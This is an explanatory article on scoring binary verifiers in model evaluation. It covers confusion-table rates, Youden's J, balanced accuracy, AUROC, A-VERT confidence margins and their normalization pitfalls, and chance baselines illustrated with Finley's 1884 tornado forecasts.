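# Chance baselines and confidence scores for binary verifiers in model evaluation

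## What a binary verifier does and how its verdicts are scored

A binary verifier is a program or model that marks another model's answer as correct or incorrect. Benchmarks use verifiers to turn thousands of written answers into one accuracy figure, and developers use them in training to reward a model for answers marked correct. Many verifiers also give a confidence score with each verdict. Researchers compute other numbers, such as accuracy or AUROC, to measure the verifier's performance over a whole dataset. Readers easily confuse these metrics with confidence scores because both often range from 0 to 1.

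Suppose someone asks a language model what color the sky is, and it replies "On a clear day, blue." If the stored answer is "blue", a person can see that the two agree, but a program that compares them character by character marks the reply incorrect. The same problem occurs in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal as numbers but different as strings.

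*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines a binary verifier as a function that takes a question, a response and a reference answer, and returns a verdict of 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. In the paper, the verifier first finds the final answer in the response, which may contain pages of reasoning and several candidate answers, then decides whether that answer is equivalent to the reference. Either step can fail, and it is impossible to tell from the verdict alone which one did.

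### The main kinds of verifier

String and rule checkers extract the final answer and compare it with the reference, usually after tidying the notation. Embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. A verifier can then accept a response that is closer to known correct answers than to known wrong ones. Rerankers serve the same purpose but process a pair of texts together and output a single relevance score. Language-model judges read the response and write a verdict. Execution-based checkers, used for code and formal proofs, run the program against tests or pass the proof to a proof checker.

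Judges differ in their training and in whether they see a reference answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) distinguishes models fine-tuned to check an answer against a reference from general-purpose models prompted to act as verifiers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied models that see only the problem and a proposed solution, reason in writing, and finish with "Correct" or "Incorrect".

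The verdicts of rule checkers depend heavily on how the checkers are configured, even though they are deterministic. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct mathematical answers without changing their meaning. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Sometimes adding a period at the end of an answer changed the verdict from acceptance to rejection.

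### Reference groups, response classes and confidence

The phrase "answer groups" can refer to two things. The verifier in *A-VERT* (Aguirre, Caso and colleagues, 2025) is built from embedding and reranking models and needs two sets of example answers for each question. For the sky question, the correct set contains strings like "it is blue", and the wrong set contains "Probably green" and a suggestion to ask a meteorologist. The verifier scores the response against every string, keeps the best score from each set, and returns the verdict of the set with the higher score. These sets are called the reference groups, and they exist before any model has answered the question.

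Trusted labels divide the responses into two classes, right and wrong. In *A-VERT*, people labeled 16,380 responses by hand. A response in the right class can still match the wrong reference group. For example, "Blue, because of the way air scatters sunlight" is a right answer, but the verifier would reject it if its closest match were a string about refraction in the wrong group. The sizes of the response classes are also unrelated to the sizes of the reference groups. A ten-option question has one correct option and nine wrong ones to match against, whether the model under test gets 10% or 90% of such questions right.

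Labels can come from people, from a model, or from the way the responses were made. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o label every response twice and then had people check all the responses in their test sets. Xin needed no labeling, because a rewrite that preserves the meaning of a correct answer is also correct. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of responses with trusted labels a golden set, and every dataset-level measure below requires one.

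A confidence score describes one verdict on one response and can be computed without knowing whether the verdict is right. *A-VERT* takes the best score from the correct group and the best score from the wrong group, then divides each by their sum so that the results add up to 1. The margin is the absolute difference between these normalized scores. If the best match in the correct group scores 0.6 and the best match in the wrong group scores 0.2, the normalized scores are 0.75 and 0.25 and the margin is 0.5. A verdict with a wide margin can still be wrong. Aguirre and colleagues also report a balanced accuracy of 0.956 for their best reranker, but this figure is calculated from human labels across the whole dataset and does not show which individual verdicts are doubtful.

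### The two-by-two table

Suppose a verifier judges 200 responses, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong according to trusted labels. It marks 144 of the right responses and 8 of the wrong ones as correct.

| | Marked correct | Marked incorrect | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right responses | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Wrong responses | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

The 16 right responses in the second column are false negatives, and the 8 wrong responses in the first are false positives. Nearly everything people report about a verifier's verdicts comes from these four cells:

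- Prevalence is the share of responses in the positive class, here the right ones: 160/200 = 0.80.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right responses that the verifier marks correct: 144/160 = 0.90.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that it marks correct: 8/40 = 0.20.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that agree with the labels: (144 + 32)/200 = 0.88.
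- Youden's J is TPR minus FPR: 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70.
- Balanced accuracy is the mean of TPR and (1 − FPR): (0.90 + 0.80)/2 = 0.85.

Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so it always ranks verifiers in the same order as J. Accuracy also depends on the proportion of responses that are right. If the same verifier were run on 100 right and 100 wrong responses, with the same TPR and FPR, its accuracy would fall to 0.85, but J and balanced accuracy would not change.

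*Evaluation* (Powers, 2020) calls J informedness and treats it as the probability that a prediction is informed rather than a product of chance. The verifier in the table, with a J of 0.70, has the same rates as one that judges correctly on a random 70% of responses and accepts each of the others with probability 2/3, though it may work quite differently. The rates in this example are a TPR of 0.70 + 0.30 × 2/3 = 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 × 2/3 = 0.20.

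Collot and colleagues arrive at J from the problem of comparing models. The verifier in the table accepts 152 of 200 responses, so the model's measured success rate is 76%, while its true rate is 80%. For a second model that is right 60% of the time, the measured rate would be, on average, 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 62%. The measured gap between the models is then 14 points, which is J times the true gap of 20. This holds as long as the verifier has the same TPR and FPR on both models' responses.

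J can be calculated from published error rates by subtracting the share of correct responses rejected and the share of incorrect responses accepted from 1. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, in which a rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no incorrect ones, for a J of 0.896. A language-model verifier in the same comparison rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones, for a J of 0.502.

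The table is accurate only if its labels are. *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark paper on olympiad-level problem solving, reports 6,720 judgements from a two-stage verifier in which a language model rechecks the responses that the rules reject. The rules accepted 739 responses, the language model accepted another 1,753, and both stages rejected 4,228. With the combined verdict as the label, the rules alone have a TPR of 739/2,492, or about 0.30, and an FPR of 0. The FPR is an assumption, as *StudyBench* acknowledges, because the language model never saw the 739 responses that the rules had accepted, so the table could not have recorded a false positive.

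A verifier sometimes returns no verdict, and researchers have to decide how to score those cases. One of Xin's four checkers crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the rewrites and was correct on every one it judged. Counting the failures as rejections makes the checker look strict, and dropping them makes it look perfect. Xin reports coverage, the share of inputs that got a verdict, alongside the error rates. Zhou and colleagues instead score an invalid output as 0.5, halfway between acceptance and rejection. Both approaches are defensible, but the choice changes the TPR and FPR, so readers need to know which one the researchers used.

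### Scores, pairs and the ROC curve

Everything in the two-by-two table uses verdicts. When a verifier also outputs a number that is higher for responses it treats as more likely to be right, it is possible to ask how well that number orders the responses, without choosing a cutoff. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right response scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) gives the formula as

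AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a random positive example and S⁻ the score of a random negative one.

The easiest way to compute AUROC by hand is to pair each right response with each wrong one and count the pairs in which the right one scores higher. Suppose three right responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, which makes six pairs. The right responses at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than both wrong ones, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than only the one at 0.2. The right response scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

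Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, used the same procedure on brain scans. A reader rated 109 CT images, 51 from patients with disease and 58 from patients without, on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Each of the 2,958 pairs scored 1 if the diseased patient's image had the higher rating, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, and the average was 0.893. Because only the order of the ratings matters, relabeling the five categories 10, 20, 30, 40 and 1,000 would not change the result. AUROC therefore cannot show whether a score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% probability.

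The curve itself comes from moving a cutoff through the scores and recording FPR and TPR at each stop. For the five responses above:

| Mark correct if the score is at least | TPR | FPR | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Plotting TPR against FPR gives a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right, and the area under it is again 0.83. TPR equals FPR on the diagonal between those corners. J is the vertical distance from that diagonal to a point on the curve, so it depends on the cutoff, whereas AUROC is a single value for the whole curve. In this example, changing only the cutoff moves J between 0 and 0.67, so anyone who reports J has to say which cutoff they used.

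A verifier that gives only verdicts has one point on the plot. J needs nothing more, which Collot and colleagues count as a practical advantage. Pair counting still works if the verdicts are treated as scores of 1 and 0, though many pairs tie. In the 200-response example, there are 160 × 40 = 6,400 pairs. The verifier ranks 4,608 of them correctly and ties 1,664. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (4,608 + 832)/6,400 = 0.85. This equals the balanced accuracy, as it always does when the only scores are verdicts.

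### What "chance" means

A verifier performs at chance when its verdicts are unrelated to correctness. It accepts right and wrong responses at the same rate, whatever that rate is, so TPR equals FPR and J is 0. For example, a program that accepts three in four responses at random would, on average, accept 120 of the 160 right responses and 30 of the 40 wrong ones, so both rates would be 0.75. In any one run, the counts will differ a little from these averages, so J will be somewhat above or below 0.

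A verifier can be at chance without making random choices. A program that accepts every response is at chance, and so is one that accepts responses with an even number of characters, provided that length is unrelated to correctness. A verifier at chance can also score above one half on some measures. Accepting every response in the 200-response example gives an accuracy of 0.80. Some measures, such as Cohen's kappa, include a correction for chance in the formula.

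Scores can also be at chance. Hanley and McNeil describe a useless score as one where a value from the first class is equally likely to fall above or below a value from the second, which is an AUROC of 0.5.

A verifier in a published table may give no useful information on some types of question. Chen and colleagues tested Math-Verify, an open-source checker for mathematical expressions, on several types of question, including classification tasks such as labeling the sentiment of a text, which are far from its intended use. On those tasks it had an accuracy of 29.66% and an F1 score of 0. F1 combines TPR with precision, the share of accepted responses that are right, and it is 0 only when the verifier accepts no right responses. All of Math-Verify's accuracy therefore came from rejecting wrong responses, and a program that rejected every response would have scored at least as well.

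## What zero, one half and one mean on each kind of score

The same value means different things on different kinds of verifier score. An AUROC of 0.5 is what a verifier with no information gets on average, whereas a J of 0.5 is well above chance. A margin of 0.5 means one reference group's score is three times the other's. A stated probability of 0.5 means the verifier rates the response as equally likely to be right or wrong.

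AUROC, balanced accuracy and J describe a whole dataset, while margins and stated probabilities are confidence scores for single responses. Readers also need to know what a high confidence score stands for. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a verifier reads a question and another model's chosen answer, then returns a verdict and an estimated probability that the answer is correct. A verdict of "incorrect" with a probability of 0.03 is therefore very confident. If the 0.03 were a margin, it would mean that the verifier rated "correct" and "incorrect" almost equally likely.

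### From raw scores to a margin

A-VERT, the verifier from Aguirre and colleagues, keeps the response's highest score in each reference group, divides both by their sum and chooses the group with the larger result. Suppose the response is "On a clear day, blue" and the scoring model gives these scores:

| Example answer | Group | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "blue, on a clear day" | Correct | 0.96 |
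| "the sky is blue" | Correct | 0.84 |
| "it is blue" | Correct | 0.78 |
| "Probably green" | Wrong | 0.24 |
| A sentence about refraction | Wrong | 0.16 |
| A suggestion to ask a meteorologist | Wrong | 0.05 |

The highest scores are 0.96 and 0.24, which add up to 1.20. The normalized scores are 0.80 and 0.20, so the verdict is "correct" and the margin is 0.60. The algorithm returns only the winning group. Aguirre and colleagues calculate the margin separately to study how confident the scoring model was.

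The other four scores have no effect on the result. This suits the task, because a right answer only has to match one phrasing, but it also makes the margin depend on which phrasings the groups contain. Aguirre and colleagues add variants of each example answer, such as "Therefore, the answer is" followed by the answer, because chat models often reply in full sentences with explanations. An extra variant can raise a group's highest score but can never lower it. Adding variants to the correct group only could therefore change some verdicts from incorrect to correct, but none from correct to incorrect.

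The margin also depends on how scores within a group are combined. Aguirre and colleagues' A-VERT software takes the maximum by default, but users can switch to the mean, or to the mean of the k highest scores. If the example uses the mean, with the same response, example answers and scoring model, the two groups score 0.86 and 0.15, and the margin rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

### Reading a margin of 0 or 1

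Aguirre and colleagues interpret a margin of 0 as equal weight on both groups, or "random choice", and a margin of 1 as total confidence in the selected group. "Random choice" is a loose description even for a single response, because the algorithm needs a rule for picking between tied groups, and common software functions return the first. If the correct group is listed first, every tie becomes an acceptance.

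The phrase is more misleading if readers apply it to the verifier as a whole. A verifier that always favors the right group, but only by a weight of 0.51 to 0.49, has a margin of 0.02 on every response and a balanced accuracy of 1. If a verifier instead puts all the weight on the "correct" group for every response, every margin is 1, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5 because it accepts everything.

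A margin of 1 only requires the losing group's highest score to be 0. The response "People say it is blue, but it is green" contains one of the correct example answers word for word. A scoring model that is overly sensitive to shared wording might give 0.9 to "it is blue" and 0 to every answer in the wrong group. The verifier would then accept a wrong response with the maximum margin of 1.

Aguirre and colleagues used their human labels to test whether wide margins go with correct verdicts. They sorted the verdicts of their best scoring model, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, and drew a box plot of the margins in each group. They thought a good scoring model should have margins near 0 for wrong verdicts and near 1 for correct ones.

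Aguirre and colleagues report that margins were smaller on mistakes than on correct verdicts, and suggest that this could help users discard doubtful results. The difference was clearer on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions with open-ended answers, than on the multiple-choice exams MMLU and MMLU-Pro. They think this may be because exam writers choose wrong options that are close in meaning to the right one. If so, a margin that is low for a bAbI question may be ordinary for an exam question, even with the same scoring model.

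### What normalization hides

The following three responses all get a verdict of "correct":

| Highest score, correct group | Highest score, wrong group | Normalized scores | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.91 and 0.09 | 0.82 |

In the top row, the response closely matches a correct answer and no wrong one. In the middle row, the response matches both correct and wrong answers well, and the verdict depends on a small difference. In the bottom row, the response matches neither, but it has the widest margin of the three.

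The margin depends only on the ratio of the two highest scores. If the larger is k times the smaller, the margin is (k − 1)/(k + 1). A ratio of 9 gives 0.80 and a ratio of 10 gives 0.82, whether the scores are close to 1 or 0.

Responses that match neither group are common enough to matter. A model may refuse to answer, object that the question is faulty, or answer a different question. A-VERT's annotators labeled refusals and objections as wrong, so accepting one because it scored 0.02 against 0.002 would be a confident false positive. Keeping the raw scores next to the margin makes these responses easy to find.

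Aguirre and colleagues propose two improvements. One is to add groups for refusals and for complaints about the question. The other is to measure a baseline similarity, using texts drawn from the question's context. If unrelated text from the same question also scored about 0.02, that would show that the response in the bottom row had not matched anything.

### Why margins from different scoring models are not comparable

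Scoring models use different parts of the scale. Embedding models usually compare texts by cosine similarity, which can range from −1 to 1 but may cover a much narrower range in practice. According to its model card on Hugging Face, the embedding model *multilingual e5 base* produces similarities of around 0.7 to 1.0. If the best match in one group scored 1.0 and the best match in the other scored 0.7, the margin would be 0.3/1.7, or about 0.18. A verifier built on this model could hardly exceed that margin, however clear the answer.

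The narrow range comes from how the model was trained. Its training objective rewards scoring a matching text above non-matching ones, after dividing every similarity by a "temperature" of 0.01 and taking the exponential. Similarities of 0.90 and 0.85 then become a ratio of e⁵, or about 148 to 1, so the model can satisfy the objective without scoring unrelated texts near 0. A-VERT's normalization turns the same pair into a margin of 0.05/1.75, or about 0.03.

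Other embedding models behave similarly. In *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*, an online discussion of one such model, a user complains that unrelated sentences score 0.79 instead of 0. The reply is that the scores are good for ordering texts but are not a strong reference for deciding whether a text is relevant. A-VERT needs only the order for its verdicts, and a larger E5 model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 in the tests by Aguirre and colleagues, but that result does not show that the size of the margin is meaningful.

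Rerankers can spread their scores across the whole scale. vLLM Ascend's guide *Qwen3-Reranker*, which covers software for running A-VERT's best scoring model, gives an example with the question "What is the capital of China?" and two texts. The text about Beijing scores 0.994 and the one about gravity scores 0.0000007, so the margin would be about 0.994. A rule that trusts only margins above 0.2 would keep this verdict but reject every verdict from the E5 model, right or wrong.

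### Checking the scale before normalizing

Dividing by the sum makes sense only if the scores are zero or positive and a higher score means a closer match. The same reranker can give negative scores. For the same question and texts, the model card from Qwen, its developer, lists scores of 5.0625 for Beijing and −14.25 for gravity. By default, the scores are raw logit differences, which can be any positive or negative number.

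The two scores add up to −9.1875. Dividing by this negative sum reverses their order, so Beijing gets −0.55 and the irrelevant text about gravity gets 1.55. The margin of 2.10 reveals the mistake, because a margin cannot be above 1. The mistake is harder to notice when both scores are negative. For example, −2 and −6 become 0.25 and 0.75, which look like a normal result with a margin of 0.50, although the closer match now has the lower score.

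The remedy is to pass each raw score x through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), before normalizing. This puts every score between 0 and 1 without changing their order. Qwen's model card explains how to turn on the sigmoid.

The direction of the scale can also be wrong. Aguirre and colleagues say that the score should be higher when two texts are closer in meaning, but their formula for embedding models is 1 minus the cosine similarity, a distance that is lower for closer texts. Suppose each group has a single example answer, with a similarity of 0.95 for the correct one and 0.80 for the wrong one. The distances are 0.05 and 0.20, which normalize to 0.20 and 0.80, so the wrong group scores higher by 0.60. If the similarities were normalized instead, the correct group would score higher by 0.09.

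When a group has several example answers, taking the maximum distance would also pick the worst match instead of the best. The embedding models' balanced accuracies in the A-VERT study were well above 0.5, so the experiments probably used similarity, and the formula in the paper is probably a mistake. Anyone who implements the formula should still test it first on a response that is clearly correct.

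### Margin, winning share and probability

Some verifiers report the winner's share of the weight instead of the margin. With two groups, the shares add up to 1 and their difference is the margin, so

winning share = (1 + margin)/2.

A margin of 0 corresponds to a share of 0.5, and a margin of 0.5 corresponds to a share of 0.75. "Confidence 0.6" in a table could mean a share of 0.6 (a margin of 0.2) or a margin of 0.6 (a share of 0.8).

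Both scales are in current use. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested models that return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no text. For yes-or-no questions, such a model returns P(yes), and the verdict is "yes" if this is above 0.5. The paper defines confidence as 2|P(yes) − 0.5|, which is the margin between "yes" and "no". A P(yes) of 0.05 gives a verdict of "no" with a winning share of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.90.

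The conversion works only for two options. In another setup, Rao and Callison-Burch let the model choose "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess". With three options, equal weight gives each a share of one third, so 0.4 can be the largest share. The same would apply to A-VERT if it had a third group for refusals.

Unlike the winning share and the margin, P(yes) shows which side won. It runs from a confident "no" at 0 to a confident "yes" at 1. If a verifier gives a P(yes) of 0.9 to every right response and 0.1 to every wrong one, ranking responses by P(yes) gives an AUROC of 1. But the margin is 0.8 for every response, so ranking by margin produces only ties and an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

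A language-model judge can also supply a P(yes), because before it writes anything it assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no" together. This division can hide the same problem as the bottom row of the A-VERT table. If the "yes" tokens have a total probability of 0.02 and the "no" tokens have 0.002, P(yes) is 0.91, even though the judge would almost certainly have written something else.

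Some commercial services show only the 20 most likely tokens, a limit that *Auditing the Judge* also examines. If no form of "no" is among the 20 and the researcher counts its probability as 0, P(yes) is exactly 1. That value reflects the missing probability for "no" as much as the judge's confidence.

P(yes) contains more information than the verdict. In the earlier example with five responses, the right ones scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.6 and 0.2, for an AUROC of 0.83. If the verifier reported only whether each score was above 0.5, the right responses would score 1, 1 and 0, and the wrong ones 1 and 0. Two of the six right-wrong pairs would be in the correct order, three would tie and one would be reversed, so AUROC would fall to 3.5/6, or 0.58. *Auditing the Judge* leaves bare verdicts out of its main comparison because, although their AUROC is valid, ties discard most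 of the ranking.

A stated probability looks like P(yes) but comes from the judge's written output. The judge can write "correct" and then give a probability of 0.3, so researchers have to decide which to believe. The main analysis in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* uses only the verdicts. A winning share of 0.75 means that one score was three times the other, even if the share is called a probability. Researchers need labeled data to find out whether such verdicts are right 75% of the time.

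### The scales side by side

This table assumes two groups, and a verifier whose scores should be higher for right responses.

| Number | What it describes | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Margin | One verdict | Equal weight on both groups | Winner has three times the loser's weight | All weight on the winner |
| Winning share | One verdict | Impossible | Equal weight on both groups | All weight on the winner |
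| Stated probability that the response is right | One response | Certain that it is wrong | Undecided | Certain that it is right |
| AUROC | A dataset | Every wrong response scores above every right one | Right responses score higher in half of the pairs, counting ties as half | Every right response scores above every wrong one |
| Balanced accuracy | A dataset | Every verdict is wrong | Chance | Every verdict is right |
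| J | A dataset | Chance | Halfway from chance to perfect | Every verdict is right |

J can also be negative, reaching −1 when every verdict is wrong. A J of 0.5 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.75, so a verifier can seem to improve by 0.25 if a report switches from J to balanced accuracy.

A verifier can have an AUROC of 1 and still give wrong verdicts. Suppose two right responses score 0.4 and 0.3, and two wrong ones score 0.2 and 0.1. AUROC is 1 because every right response scores above every wrong one. With a cutoff of 0.5, however, the verifier rejects all four, so J is 0 and balanced accuracy is 0.5. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, point out that AUROC does not indicate which cutoff to use. Here any cutoff above 0.2 and up to 0.3 would make all four verdicts right.

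Scores can be informative even when their AUROC is 0.5. Suppose two right responses score 0.9 and 0.1, and two wrong ones both score 0.5. The right response scores higher in half of the pairs of one right and one wrong response, so the AUROC is 0.5. The scores still separate the classes perfectly for someone who knows to look for extreme values. *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024) notes that two identical distributions of scores have an AUROC of 0.5, but this example shows that an AUROC of 0.5 does not imply identical distributions.

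What an AUROC means also depends on which items it compares. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses it to compare correct answers with incorrect ones. *VERA* (2026), which estimates how reliable a judge's verdicts are, compares correct verdicts with incorrect ones, and a correct verdict can be one that rejects a wrong answer.

AUROC for responses and AUROC for verdicts can differ widely on the same data. Suppose a verifier gives one right response a P(yes) of 0.9 and three wrong ones 0.8, 0.45 and 0.40. The right response scores above all the wrong ones, so AUROC for responses is 1. With a cutoff of 0.5, the verifier's only mistake is accepting the response at 0.8. That verdict has a margin, |2P(yes) − 1|, of 0.6, while the three correct verdicts have margins of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2. Only one of these is above 0.6, so AUROC for verdicts, ranked by margin,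 is 1/3.

In one of *VERA*'s comparisons, a score that treated acceptances and rejections separately had an AUROC of 0.712 for verdicts, while a score that treated them alike had 0.534. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the second score hardly separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones, even though 0.534 would look like a mediocre result on a scale that started at 0.

### Reversed scores

An AUROC of 0 is the worst possible if the scores are used as they stand, but the scores are still informative. Every wrong response scores above every right one, so the scores separate the two groups perfectly. Multiplying the scores by −1 reverses the order and gives an AUROC of 1. In general, reversing the scores changes an AUROC of x to 1 − x, so an AUROC of 0.2 contains as much information about the order as one of 0.8.

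Swapping all the verdicts doesn't help a verifier with a J of 0, because J stays at 0. An AUROC of 0 is equivalent to a J of −1. The formula 2 × AUROC − 1 puts AUROC on the same scale as J, with chance at 0 and perfect reversal at −1.

Collot and colleagues note that flipping a verifier's output can correct a negative J. If the verifier from the 200-response example had its output labels swapped, it would appear to accept 16 of the 160 right responses and 32 of the 40 wrong ones, for a J of 0.10 − 0.80 = −0.70. Swapping the labels back would restore the original J of 0.70.

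Reversals often have a simple cause, such as using a distance as if it were a similarity, reading P(no) as P(yes), or labeling wrong responses as 1. *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* explains that reversing the scores or swapping the classes changes AUROC to 1 minus its original value. Two such mistakes therefore cancel out, and AUROC looks normal. Correcting only one of them then makes a good verifier look reversed.

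Flipping a verifier's verdicts is legitimate if there is a documented reason, or if one set of labeled responses shows the reversal and a separate set confirms it, but not if the direction was chosen because it scores higher on the final test. A negative J may be noise. A verifier that accepts each response with probability one half will have a J of −0.05 or lower in more than a quarter of runs on 160 right and 40 wrong responses.

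Always choosing the score direction that gives the higher AUROC also raises the chance value above 0.5. Suppose a verifier with no information ranks two right and two wrong responses without ties. The six possible orders of right and wrong are equally likely and give AUROCs of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.5. If the researcher flips every result below 0.5, the values become 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.75. The increase is smaller in larger datasets, but the average still ends up above 0.5.

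pROC, an R package for ROC analysis, chooses the score's direction by default after checking which class has the higher median score. According to pROC's *Frequently asked questions*, users who randomize their data should therefore expect an average AUROC above 0.5. The pROC manual tells users to set the direction explicitly when resampling or randomizing. Doing the same when testing a verifier is sensible, since automatic selection can also make a reversed verifier look like a working one.

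## Finding the chance value for a measure and a dataset

In 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. From March to May he had forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States favored tornadoes, usually twice a day. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
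| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 28 + 2,680 of 2,803 occasions, an accuracy of 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) quotes a letter that *Science* printed that August: "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%.

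Finley did have some skill. Of his 100 tornado forecasts, 28 came true. If he had issued them at random, fewer than two would have come true on average (100 × 51/2,803). This skill is hard to see from his accuracy because nearly all the occasions had no tornado.

In November 1884 the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a better measure, which is J. He supposed that an infallible forecaster had made some of the forecasts and that the rest were random, then solved for the infallible share. That share equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which for Finley's tornado forecasts is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or about 0.52. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, an Australian teaching page on forecast verification, gives the same figure. Forecasting "no tornado" every time gives a J of 0.

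Other measures from the same dispute are also 0 for forecasts unrelated to the weather, but their scores are not interchangeable because their scales differ. For Finley's table, Murphy lists 0.216 for Gilbert's measure, and 0.142 and 0.355 for two measures by the mathematician M. H. Doolittle.

When one class is rare, J can stay high even if most predictions of that class are wrong. If Finley had issued 216 false alarms instead of 72, his J would have fallen only from 0.52 to 0.47, although fewer than one in eight of his tornado forecasts would have been correct.

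The accuracy problem also occurs with language-model judges. Collot and colleagues compare two judges that look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which are violations. The judges have accuracies of 0.85 and 0.90, both below the 0.917 that answering "no violation" every time would score. Both judges are still informative, with J values of 0.61 and 0.49 respectively, and the less accurate judge has the higher J.

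### Chance values for a coin flip and a constant verdict

If a verifier with no information accepts right and wrong responses alike at a rate a, and the prevalence of right responses is p, the two-by-two table contains these shares of the dataset on average:

| | Marked correct | Marked incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right responses | pa | p(1 − a) |
| Wrong responses | (1 − p)a | (1 − p)(1 − a) |

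A chance verifier accepts each response with probability a, regardless of whether the response is correct. If a share p of responses are correct, its expected accuracy is the probability that verdict and label agree, pa + (1 − p)(1 − a). This is 0.5 for a coin flip (a = 0.5) at any prevalence, and p for a verifier that always answers "correct" (a = 1). TPR and FPR both equal a, so Youden's J is 0 and balanced accuracy is 0.5 for any a. Precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, is pa/a = p. F1 is 2pa/(p + a), which rises with a and reaches 2p/(1 + p) when the verifier accepts everything.

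The last column of this table gives the highest of the three baselines for a dataset in which 80% of responses are right.

| Measure | Coin flip | Always "correct" | Always "incorrect" | Highest at p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.5 | p | 1 − p | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| J | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | p | p | Undefined | 0.80 |
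| F1 | 2p/(1 + 2p) | 2p/(1 + p) | 0 | 0.89 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Average precision (large dataset) | p | p | p | 0.80 |
| Picking the one right answer out of k | 1/k | 1/k | 1/k | 1/k |

The coin-flip values for precision and F1 hold when the verifier accepts exactly half of the responses, chosen at random. They are close approximations in a large dataset if the verifier instead flips a coin independently for each response. A constant verdict has an AUROC of 0.5 because every pair of a right and a wrong response ties. The value in the last row holds when the verifier breaks ties at random. If it always picks the first tied answer, the chance value is the share of questions whose right answer comes first.

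*The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) gives most of these formulas. It considers every classifier that picks some share of the items at random, from none to all, and marks them positive. The highest expected score among these classifiers is the baseline that a new method must beat. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that no rule that ignores its inputs can do better on average, provided the measure does not depend on the order of the items. For accuracy, choosing the better constant verdict requires knowing which class is larger.

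On some measures, random guessing has a higher expected score than a constant verdict. For example, some researchers report the geometric mean of TPR and (1 − FPR), which is 0 for a verifier that always accepts or always rejects. With nine right responses and one wrong one, a verifier that accepts three of the ten at random has an expected score of about 0.40. Anyone who used only constant verdicts as the baseline would mistake that score for evidence of skill.

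### F1 and the choice of positive class

F1 is the measure in the table most likely to mislead, because its chance value is high whenever most responses are right. The verifier in the earlier 200-response example has an F1 of 0.92, only 0.03 above the 0.89 that accepting every response would score, although its J is 0.70. If the wrong responses are the positive class instead, the same verdicts have an F1 of 0.73 against a chance value of 0.33. Readers therefore need to know the prevalence and the positive class to judge an F1.

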